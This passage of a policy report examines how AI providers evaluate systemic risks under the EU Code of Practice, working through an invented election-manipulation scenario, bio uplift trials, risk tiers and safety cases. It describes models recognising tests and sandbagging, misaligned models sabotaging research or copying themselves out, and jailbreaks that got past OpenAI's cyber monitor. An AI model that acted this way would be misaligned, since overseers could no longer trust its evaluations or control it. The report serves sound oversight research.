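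Most risk models also describe only one point in time, but defenders install new protections and attackers change their methods, sometimes during a single attack. Modellers could include these reactions, but only by adding more factors for which they have little evidence. They could instead revise simple models often, although workshop participants doubted that the field had enough staff to do this. A record of every assumption and its evidence would at least help modellers see which estimates a new finding had overturned.

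Participants expected the field to need several risk models. If models built on different assumptions give similar results, there is more reason to trust those results. If they don't, comparing them can show which assumption causes the difference. Weather forecasters already combine models in this way, but they can check their forecasts within days.

The workshop paper covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some aspects of loss of control, so applying its conclusions to an election is an extrapolation. For cyberattacks, risk modellers can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to divide an attack into standard steps, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for harmful manipulation. Two providers could therefore divide the same election campaign into different steps and produce estimates that are hard to compare.

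Some participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge those models with independent information. An organisation that has helped a developer build a risk model should not audit it later. Participants also favoured giving more detail to trusted technical bodies than to the public, and suggested that a risk model's structure is often safer to share than its numerical values. In the election scenario, the provider could publish the steps and the formula, and give the AI Office the stop rates and the evasion methods that lowered them.

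## Whether an evaluation tests the scenario

The calculation for the invented election scenario depends on guesses about how many voters reply, how many of them stay at home as a result, and how many conversations the safeguards stop. A provider can replace such guesses with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. But a test result is evidence about a risk only if it would probably be different if the risk were higher or lower. The test therefore has to measure something that a step in the scenario depends on, in conditions similar to those in which the step would happen.

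A test can measure the right property in the wrong conditions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, among the early benchmarks for harmful manipulation. The invented group also needs its model to persuade someone in conversation, but the model would be talking to voters, and an AI may be much easier or harder to persuade than they are. A low score therefore wouldn't justify skipping a trial with people, though a high score would be a good reason to run one.

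### Validity and elicitation in the Code

Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Providers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the model did not see the test questions in training.

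External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. A provider can demonstrate it by having others replicate the results independently, or by securely giving the AI Office the test data and code.

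A test can be accurate and reproducible but still lack external validity. Suppose the provider in the election scenario measures the refusal rate with thousands of requests in English, and other researchers get the same figure. The group would write in the country's own language, so it might face a very different refusal rate.

Elicitation also has to fit the scenario, since the Code requires testers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the misuse actors. If a well-funded attacker could retrain a stolen model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, testers who only try prompts will underestimate the danger. Testers must also test the model as it is expected to be used, including with tools such as the election group's messaging service.

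These requirements are minimums. The Code separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so a provider can't excuse careless testing by imagining a careless attacker.

Refusals often make capability tests understate what a model can do. If a model refuses 40% of the questions and answers the rest correctly, it scores 60%, although someone who got past the refusals might get correct answers to nearly all of them. The Code therefore requires providers to give testers suitable access to the model and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Suitable access can include the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

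### Biological risk

Nobody can safely test a biological attack from beginning to end, so evaluators test single steps, such as whether a model helps someone plan or helps a beginner with laboratory work.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of the planning step. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25% ± 13 points and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13 points, so access to the model raised scores about 2.5-fold.

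Anthropic had estimated that a 5-fold increase would significantly raise the risk and that a 2.8-fold increase would keep it acceptable. It considered the result too close to rule out danger and released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution. That was sensible, but the trial could not have shown a 5-fold increase, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a 4-fold increase. A provider that sets a threshold as a ratio should check that its baseline is low enough for the threshold to be reached.

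A good written plan also doesn't show that its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 novices. Some could use language models and the others only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

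So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic distinguishes the ability to make known chemical and biological weapons ("CB-1") from the ability to make novel ones ("CB-2"). It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

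The Opus 4 trial would be poor evidence for the CB-2 judgement. Its participants planned how to acquire a weapon, whereas a CB-2 scenario involves experts with money and equipment trying to design something new. Evaluators would have to compare what experts can design with and without the model.

### GovAI's recommendations on biological risk

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies three obstacles to oversight. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. Providers have concentrated on ordinary public access and considered other deployments less consistently. Outsiders know little about how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings, before or after release.

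Different baselines alone can make two providers' results impossible to compare. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's trial used the internet as it was at the time. The same model could therefore provide a lot of uplift by one company's measure and less by another's, even if all three companies tested it perfectly.

The neglected deployments include trusted access programmes, in which a provider gives vetted users, such as medical researchers, capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic wants to widen access to Fable 5 partly in this way. In these programmes, the dangerous actor could be an employee of an approved laboratory, or someone who has stolen an employee's login, and could face weaker filters than an ordinary customer. A test of the public version would provide little evidence about that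 scenario.

The report makes nine recommendations. Its five priorities are:

- evaluating biological risks in trusted access deployments
- setting up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- reporting how well safeguards work and how well they withstand misuse
- linking capability thresholds to named responses
- reporting biological uplift in a standard format

A standard format would be the cheapest of these for most providers, but it would solve the baseline problem only if it also specified what to compare the model with. Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

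Some recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The AI Office is also commissioning its own tests, which could be easier to compare. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio belongs to the same consortium as GovAI, so GovAI is both advising on the rules and helping the regulator apply them.

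### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are the easiest tests to compare, because anyone can run them. *Bench-2-CoP*, from August 2025, counted how many questions in six well-known benchmarks concern the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. The researchers used a language model to classify all 194,955 questions, after checking its labels against those of experts on a sample of 597.

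Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research. For each of the Code's four specified risks, the table compares the study's total with the questions on the capabilities most directly involved.

| Specified risk | All questions the study linked to it | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
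| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 (knowledge of such threats) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 16 (5 on autonomy and 11 on self-reasoning) |

Harmful manipulation accounts for 88% of the questions, and the researchers conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping. But nearly all of those questions concern factual errors or social bias. A model that never made a factual error could still talk someone out of voting, so the 642 questions, or 0.3%, are a better guide to coverage of the election scenario. Even those are mostly exam-style, while the group would need a model that could hold a conversation.

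The study can't show that companies failed to test for dangerous capabilities, because it excluded coding benchmarks and confidential evaluations. Its survey also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biology tests from SecureBio, which were not among the six benchmarks. But a provider that assessed biological or cyber risk using only scores from these six would have almost no relevant evidence.

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Vanschoren points out that general capability scores may not reveal that a model readily helps with cyberattacks, and that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous. He proposes a "dual trigger" for deciding which models pose systemic risk, combining benchmarks of general capability with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour. Evaluators would first give every model cheap capability tests and efficient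 checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold or were intended for high-risk uses would then undergo expensive tests of particular risks.

Vanschoren based the proposal on the third draft of the Code, and it is not the Commission's position. It may also fit poorly with the AI Act, because a weaker model with harmful tendencies could be dangerous without meeting the definition of systemic risk. But a provider could use the same combination when planning its own tests.

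### What changes when the setting changes

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* introduced the Systemic Risk Index in September 2026. The index is based on 18 models' responses to 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers first run each item as published, then change its wording or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They then place the request in a simulated workplace with instructions, documents and pressure to finish a task. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

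Changing the wording or framing made little difference on average. The simulated workplace had a larger effect, with seven models scoring higher than on the original items and eleven scoring lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 80 to 88. A provider therefore can't assume that a model's original benchmark score is a cautious estimate of how it will behave in use.

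The researchers also compared two ways of combining scores from the changed versions, either averaging all of them or counting only the lowest score for each item. The worst-case scores were between 14 and 37 points lower than the averages. The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 88 on average and 73 in the worst case, and largest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 72 and 36.

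Part of this fall comes from taking the lowest of several scores, which is below their average whenever the scores vary, even by chance. But the lowest score matches the election scenario more closely than the average does, because the invented group could rephrase a refused request until the model complied.

Users of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The combined score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability. For example, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when *w* is 0, about 57 when *w* is 0.5, and 40 when *w* is 1. The order of the models can change with *w*, so readers need to know *w* to interpret a ranking.

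Changing a test can also change what it measures. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of tone did, though that sample had just 16 items. The researchers acknowledge that manipulation items are especially hard to rewrite. Some of the lower scores in that category may therefore reflect a different question rather than a less safe model.

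### What a report must disclose

An outsider who sees only a score can't check for any of these problems. In the Model Report, signatories must disclose all evaluation results relevant to a systemic risk and describe the tasks, how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and resources the testers had. They must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines.

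These details can change what a score means. Solving 60% of a set of laboratory problems is alarming if experts solve 40%, but probably not if undergraduates solve 90%. If the scorers gave credit only for perfect answers, the model may have been useful on more than 60% of the problems.

The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets the AI Office examine individual answers as well as the score. The samples must be random because a provider could otherwise choose flattering ones. Five samples can still miss a scoring error. If an error affects one answer in five, the samples will include at least one affected answer about 67% of the time. If it affects one in twenty, that chance falls to about 23%, and the AI Office would need about 60 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when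 a decision depends on one evaluation.

The public sees much less. STREAM, a voluntary standard for public model reports that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers some of the missing detail, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a developer explains how a test relates to a threat, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and any human baseline performed, and how the results affected its conclusions. The standard includes a three-page template, so the extra work should be modest for a company that already has the information.

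STREAM's requirement to explain how a test relates to a threat is especially useful because it exposes tests that don't correspond to any part of a scenario. But a developer can report a badly designed test in full, so readers still have to look for flaws, even though good reporting makes them easier to find.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and testers must use methods that minimise this risk.

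*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning about its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

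The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens a good result much more than a bad one. A model that behaves dangerously in a realistic test can clearly do so, whatever it thought about the setting, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does, but still passes only 10% of the time when it doesn't. It would then pass 55% of the time, and the chance that the model is unsafe after a pass would be 0.11 ÷ 0.91, or about 12%, roughly five times as high.

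Testers can make evaluations more realistic, look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. These methods are incomplete, because a model might recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. Providers also need evidence from real use. According to *CADE's Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the international report found that pre-deployment evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour.

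### Measuring the effect on voters

In the election scenario, the provider would most like to know how many people don't vote because of a conversation with its model. The most direct study would randomly assign voters to three groups before a real election and compare their turnout. In the first group, the model would pose as a fellow citizen in text conversations and discourage people from voting. The second group would have the same kind of conversation with an older tool, and the third would talk about something unrelated. No ethics board should approve this study, because if the model's persuasion worked, the study would keep people from voting.

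Researchers could instead hold a vote among paid volunteers on how to spend real money, for example on one of several local charities. The volunteers would agree in advance to a study that might mislead them. Before the result became final, the researchers would explain everything and let anyone who had abstained vote. The conversations would be in the country's language and last for several messages. The researchers would use the model version with the fewest safeguards, because the study is about persuasion. The provider would separately measure how many conversations its safeguards stop.

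The study would need about 15,000 people in each group. In the risk model's invented figures, conversations with the new model kept 2% of voters at home, compared with 0.5% for older tools. If 70% would otherwise have voted, turnout would be 68% with the new model and 69.5% with older tools. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

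With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be almost 6 percentage points either way. A provider could truthfully report "no significant effect" from such a study even if the model kept four times as many people at home as older tools did. The AI Office should therefore ask for the smallest effect the study could have detected.

Even the large study's results might not carry over from a vote on charities to a national election. People may care less about the charities and be easier to discourage, or they may abstain less because voting takes only a click. The provider could partly address this with a second trial in which the model openly encourages people to vote in a real election, and check the effect against official turnout records where the law allows it. That trial would measure whether conversations with the model change real turnout, though it would test encouragement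 and the scenario involves discouragement.

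## Risk tiers and the mitigations tied to them

If the trial in the invented election scenario shows that the model leads 2% of voters to stay home, the provider could withhold the model, add filters or release it anyway. The provider should choose between these options in its Framework before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be under pressure to release a finished model on schedule.

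Providers usually tie mitigations to risk tiers with a conditional rule. If a model's measured capability reaches a certain tier, a named safeguard of tested strength must be in place before the provider goes ahead. The rule can fail if the measurement has little to do with the danger, if people disagree about when the rule applies, or if the provider never specified how strong the safeguard must be.

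### Paired indicators and safety margins

Risk managers call the measurement on the "if" side a key risk indicator. It shows how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on a test of laboratory skills. They call the measurement on the "then" side a key control indicator. It shows how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of harmful requests it blocks while skilled testers try to get around it. The provider sets a threshold for each indicator, and once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

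OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes a clear risk indicator for biology. Scientists wrote three questions about errors in each of 52 laboratory protocols, and 12 PhD experts answered them. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. It also counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so declining to answer can't make a model look less capable.

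Under the Code, signatories must define tiers in terms of capabilities, though they may add propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In the Framework, signatories must outline the mitigations they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, which gives them a reason to start building safeguards early.

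The Code doesn't require the Framework to state how strong each mitigation must be. Once signatories have a model, they explain in the Model Report why the mitigations are robust enough and what their limitations are. A Framework could therefore define its tiers precisely but describe its safeguards very vaguely.

OpenAI may have no public tier for cyber offence above the level its model Astra has reached. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold has almost the same wording as the top cyber tier in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*. To follow the Code for Astra, OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier, in its full Framework if not in the public summary.

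A tier that no model has reached is also less useful if the provider hasn't decided how to respond to it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier. eWeek reported that OpenAI was still preparing the new version in mid-August 2026, after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

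The safety margin is the distance between the point where a provider acts and the point where it thinks the risk would become unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty that the margin must cover: changes in the sources of risk, such as a model that improves after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation; and mitigations that people get around or switch off. A provider can build in a margin by setting a lower threshold for the risk indicator, a higher one for the control indicator, or both.

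OpenAI used a margin of this kind for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. On one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for "High" cyber capability, the level below Critical. The security lab Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still applied its High safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached High capability.

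Margins are harder to keep when the required response is drastic. A provider has more reason to decide it hasn't reached a threshold if reaching it means having to pause than if it only means adding a filter. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, reports that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

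### xAI's honesty score and loss of control

In August 2025, xAI set its threshold for loss of control at a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark. The threshold was measurable but a poor guide to that risk. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that language models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure, so xAI's limit fell within the normal range for models at the time. Telling models to be honest improved their honesty by about 12%. xAI listed such an instruction among its safeguards, so a model near the limit could pass with the instruction and fail without it, even though its ability to escape human control would be the same.

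Honesty helps with control somewhat, because developers can supervise a model more easily if it tells them the truth. But a model that lies under pressure may be too compliant, which is a different problem from resisting its developer. A model that was hiding its intentions could also pass by answering honestly whenever it recognised the test. A score of 49% on MASK would therefore be very weak evidence that people could keep control of a model, though *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* goes a little far in concluding that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

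A week after publishing the threshold, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the model card, quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with coding agents, because they act on their own. If xAI was right that the score didn't matter for this model, it should have written that exception into the rule beforehand. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had a dishonesty rate of 49%.

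The MASK threshold would not meet the Code's requirements by itself either, because it is based on a tendency to lie, which is a propensity, and the Code requires tiers to be based on capabilities. xAI has since dropped the threshold and now lists behavioural tests, simulated deployments in isolated environments and monitoring after release. These could reveal much more about loss of control than MASK did, but xAI does not specify any result that would stop a release.

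### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's table of cyber thresholds lists the risk associated with each threshold and the safeguards required. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

The safeguards column contains no further condition, but the risk column describes how a model might get around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

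The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI had already called its wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it.

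The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had ranked first on benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The table's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. A second table in the same document gives only weak support to OpenAI's. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in any model with High capability. That entry would be unnecessary for cyber models if High cyber capability already triggered the safeguards, but it would still be useful for models with High capability in biology.

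In practice, the two readings differ on whether OpenAI must give evidence that a model lacks autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI argue in a safeguards report that a model is safe because it lacks autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have used GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but it would have had to make that argument with evidence. On OpenAI's reading, it needed no report unless the model showed autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations for autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

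A later incident made this gap look more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards. The incident is a good reason not to make safeguards depend on a capability that the company can't yet measure well, though it involved a different model and doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

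California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its framework under SB 53. A future dispute under California law could therefore depend on the newer text, which doesn't contain the disputed requirement.

Rules about when to test a model can be just as unclear. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

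### Safeguards with no required strength

xAI lists three safeguards in its current Framework: training the model to decline harmful requests, instructing it to refuse them, and filtering questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also says that it tests whether known and unpublished jailbreaks, meaning techniques for getting around safeguards, work on its models in the cyber domain. But it doesn't set a pass mark for any of these. A filter that stopped 30% of dangerous requests would fit the description as well as one that stopped 99%.

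The December 2025 version did have a control indicator for biology and chemistry, the limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI didn't say whether the questions included attempts to get around the safeguards. If they didn't, a model could meet the limit and still be easy for a determined attacker to misuse.

The same gap appears in documents companies wrote for legal compliance. In its public *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its mitigations without assigning them to its risk tiers. Gallagher criticises Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document for defining tiers without binding mitigations. OpenAI goes further in its *Preparedness Framework*, where it promises to identify a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it.

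### Published tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex provides one of the better examples of a risk tier tied to tested safeguards. Because OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity, it trained the model to refuse harmful actions, monitored conversations automatically, tracked suspicious accounts and required heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity.

The conversation monitor has two stages. A fast filter picks out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether it is dangerous. The table shows OpenAI's published test results for these safeguards.

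| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fast filter on examples resembling real traffic | Caught more than 90% of cybersecurity content |
| Slower monitor on difficult user prompts | Caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts; 37.1% of its warnings were correct |
| Slower monitor on difficult model responses | Caught 88.8% of dangerous responses; 24.1% of its warnings were correct |
| 1,375 hours spent looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests | 6 complete and 14 partial jailbreaks |
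| 2,151 hours spent looking for dangerous content that the monitor missed | 132 confirmed misses |
| About 10 hours of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | A universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of harmful requests within 200 attempts |

The difficult examples included attacks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so the current version probably does better on ordinary traffic. If its errors on prompts and responses were independent, it would miss both the prompt and the response about 2.5% of the time (0.222 × 0.112). But a good jailbreak may well defeat both checks, so the true figure could be much higher.

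OpenAI concluded from the first two campaigns that getting past the monitor took a lot of effort, since its testers needed about 230 hours for each complete universal jailbreak. The UK institute's result is strong evidence against that conclusion, although its staff had worked with similar models before and needed many attempts per request. OpenAI also observed that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups found none. The monitor may therefore be adequate against amateurs but much weaker against experts.

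OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks should not block the release, because an attacker would still face account monitoring and the company could fix known weaknesses quickly. This is plausible, since 200 attempts at one harmful request should attract attention. But the system card doesn't give the number an outsider would need to check it, which is how many attempts an account can make before OpenAI suspends it.

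The 90% minimum for the fast filter is the only clear pass mark in these results. OpenAI may have set others in its internal safeguards report, but the public can't tell whether six universal jailbreaks fell within a limit set in advance or whether the company accepted them after seeing the result. Even so, the figures are detailed enough for an expert to dispute OpenAI's decision, while xAI's list is too sparse for that.

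### A tier and safeguard for the election scenario

In the invented election scenario, the risk indicator is the share of people in the volunteer trial whom the model keeps from voting, minus the share whom older tools keep from voting. The control indicator is the share of conversations that the safeguards stop when testers with the group's skills and access try to evade them.

Suppose the provider will accept at most 450 extra lost votes from a campaign of 100,000 conversations. It could then set these invented tiers, using the upper end of the trial's uncertainty range as a safety margin.

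| Tier | Extra people kept from voting, upper end of the range | What the provider must do before release | Most extra votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.4 percentage points | Monitor use after release | 400 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 3 points | Show that safeguards stop at least 85% of conversations under evasion | 3,000 × 15% = 450 |
| 3 | Above 3 points | Disable messaging connections for ordinary paid accounts | No estimate until the provider tests the restriction |

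In the invented trial, the difference was 1.5 points. With 15,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 1 point, so the upper end of the range is about 2.5 points, which puts the model in tier 2. The safeguards stop 80% of conversations in ordinary use but only 40% when users try hard to evade them, so they fail the 85% requirement. The provider must strengthen them and repeat the test, or release the model without the messaging connection.

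Because of this margin, even a model no more persuasive than older tools would probably land in tier 2 after a trial of this size. To show that such a model belonged in tier 1, the provider would need about 100,000 people in each group. For most models, building the safeguard would be cheaper than proving it unnecessary. OpenAI made a similar choice when it applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without being certain that the model needed them.

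### Proceeding because competitors already have

Some frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a provider relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. The reasoning is that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm.

The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, and it may make the change only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective. The public *Frontier Governance Framework*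 has no such clause.

Keeping safeguards slightly better than a competitor's isn't enough to prevent extra harm. Suppose, in the election scenario, that a competitor's equally persuasive model stops only 40% of conversations. By itself, it would allow 900 extra lost votes. If the group can retry each stopped conversation on the first provider's model, and that model stops 85% of them, the total rises to 990. If the provider relaxes its safeguards to 50%, still better than the competitor's, the total rises to 1,200. (These figures assume that the two companies' safeguards fail independently.)

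Such clauses can also weaken standards step by step. Once one provider has lowered its safeguards in response to a competitor, others can cite both companies as the new baseline. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor slows this down but doesn't stop it. Competition can also lead a company to drop a commitment entirely. Gallagher notes that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended ending the company's promise to pause unilaterally by pointing to competitors that were "blazing ahead".

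According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. "Exceptional" is open to interpretation, but Measure 4.2 of the Code lets signatories proceed only if the risks from their own model are acceptable, and it contains no exception for competition. A provider that relies on such a clause would therefore still have to show why its own model's risk was acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness would not be enough to show this.

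## The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a detailed justification for why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a provider submitted a list of test results and then wrote "we therefore assess the risk as low", an official would have to guess which results mattered and how they led to the conclusion.

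A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with a precisely defined claim, divides it into premises, and gives evidence for each one. The author also lists doubts that would invalidate the argument if they were true, which safety engineers call "defeaters". They must answer each defeater or explain why the risk it leaves is acceptable.

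Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because someone writing a safety case doesn't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They want safety cases to draw on risk models. In the invented election scenario, the risk model estimates how many votes would be lost, and the safety case has to show that this estimate is low enough and based on sound evidence.

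Suppose the provider has strengthened its safeguards, which now stop 88% of conversations (also an invented figure) when testers try hard to evade them. The provider wants to release the model with the messaging connection. It claims that an organised group with a modest budget and ordinary paid access could keep at most 450 more people from voting than it could with older tools.

| Premise | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
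|---|---|---|
| The model keeps at most 2.5 percentage points more people from voting than older tools do | The upper end of the range from the volunteer trial | People may be easier to discourage in a national election than in a vote on charities |
| The safeguards stop at least 88% of conversations under evasion | The repeated test, by people with the group's skills | Someone may publish a new jailbreak after the test |
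| The group can hold at most 100,000 conversations | None: the figure is an assumption | The group may open more accounts than the provider expects |
| The group falls back on older tools when the safeguards stop a conversation | None: this is also an assumption | A competitor may sell an equally persuasive model |

Without safeguards, the model would cause up to 2,500 additional lost votes. If 12% of conversations get past the safeguards, that falls to 300, which is below the limit. But at 200,000 conversations it would be 600, and nobody has checked whether the group could manage that many. The provider could close this gap by capping messages per account. If it had reported only the trial and the 88% of conversations blocked, its report could have been accurate, but the gap would have been very hard to spot.

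### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a real safety case in May 2025 on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way, so it didn't have to show that the model would not scheme, which is much harder.

An external review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), sets out the main steps:

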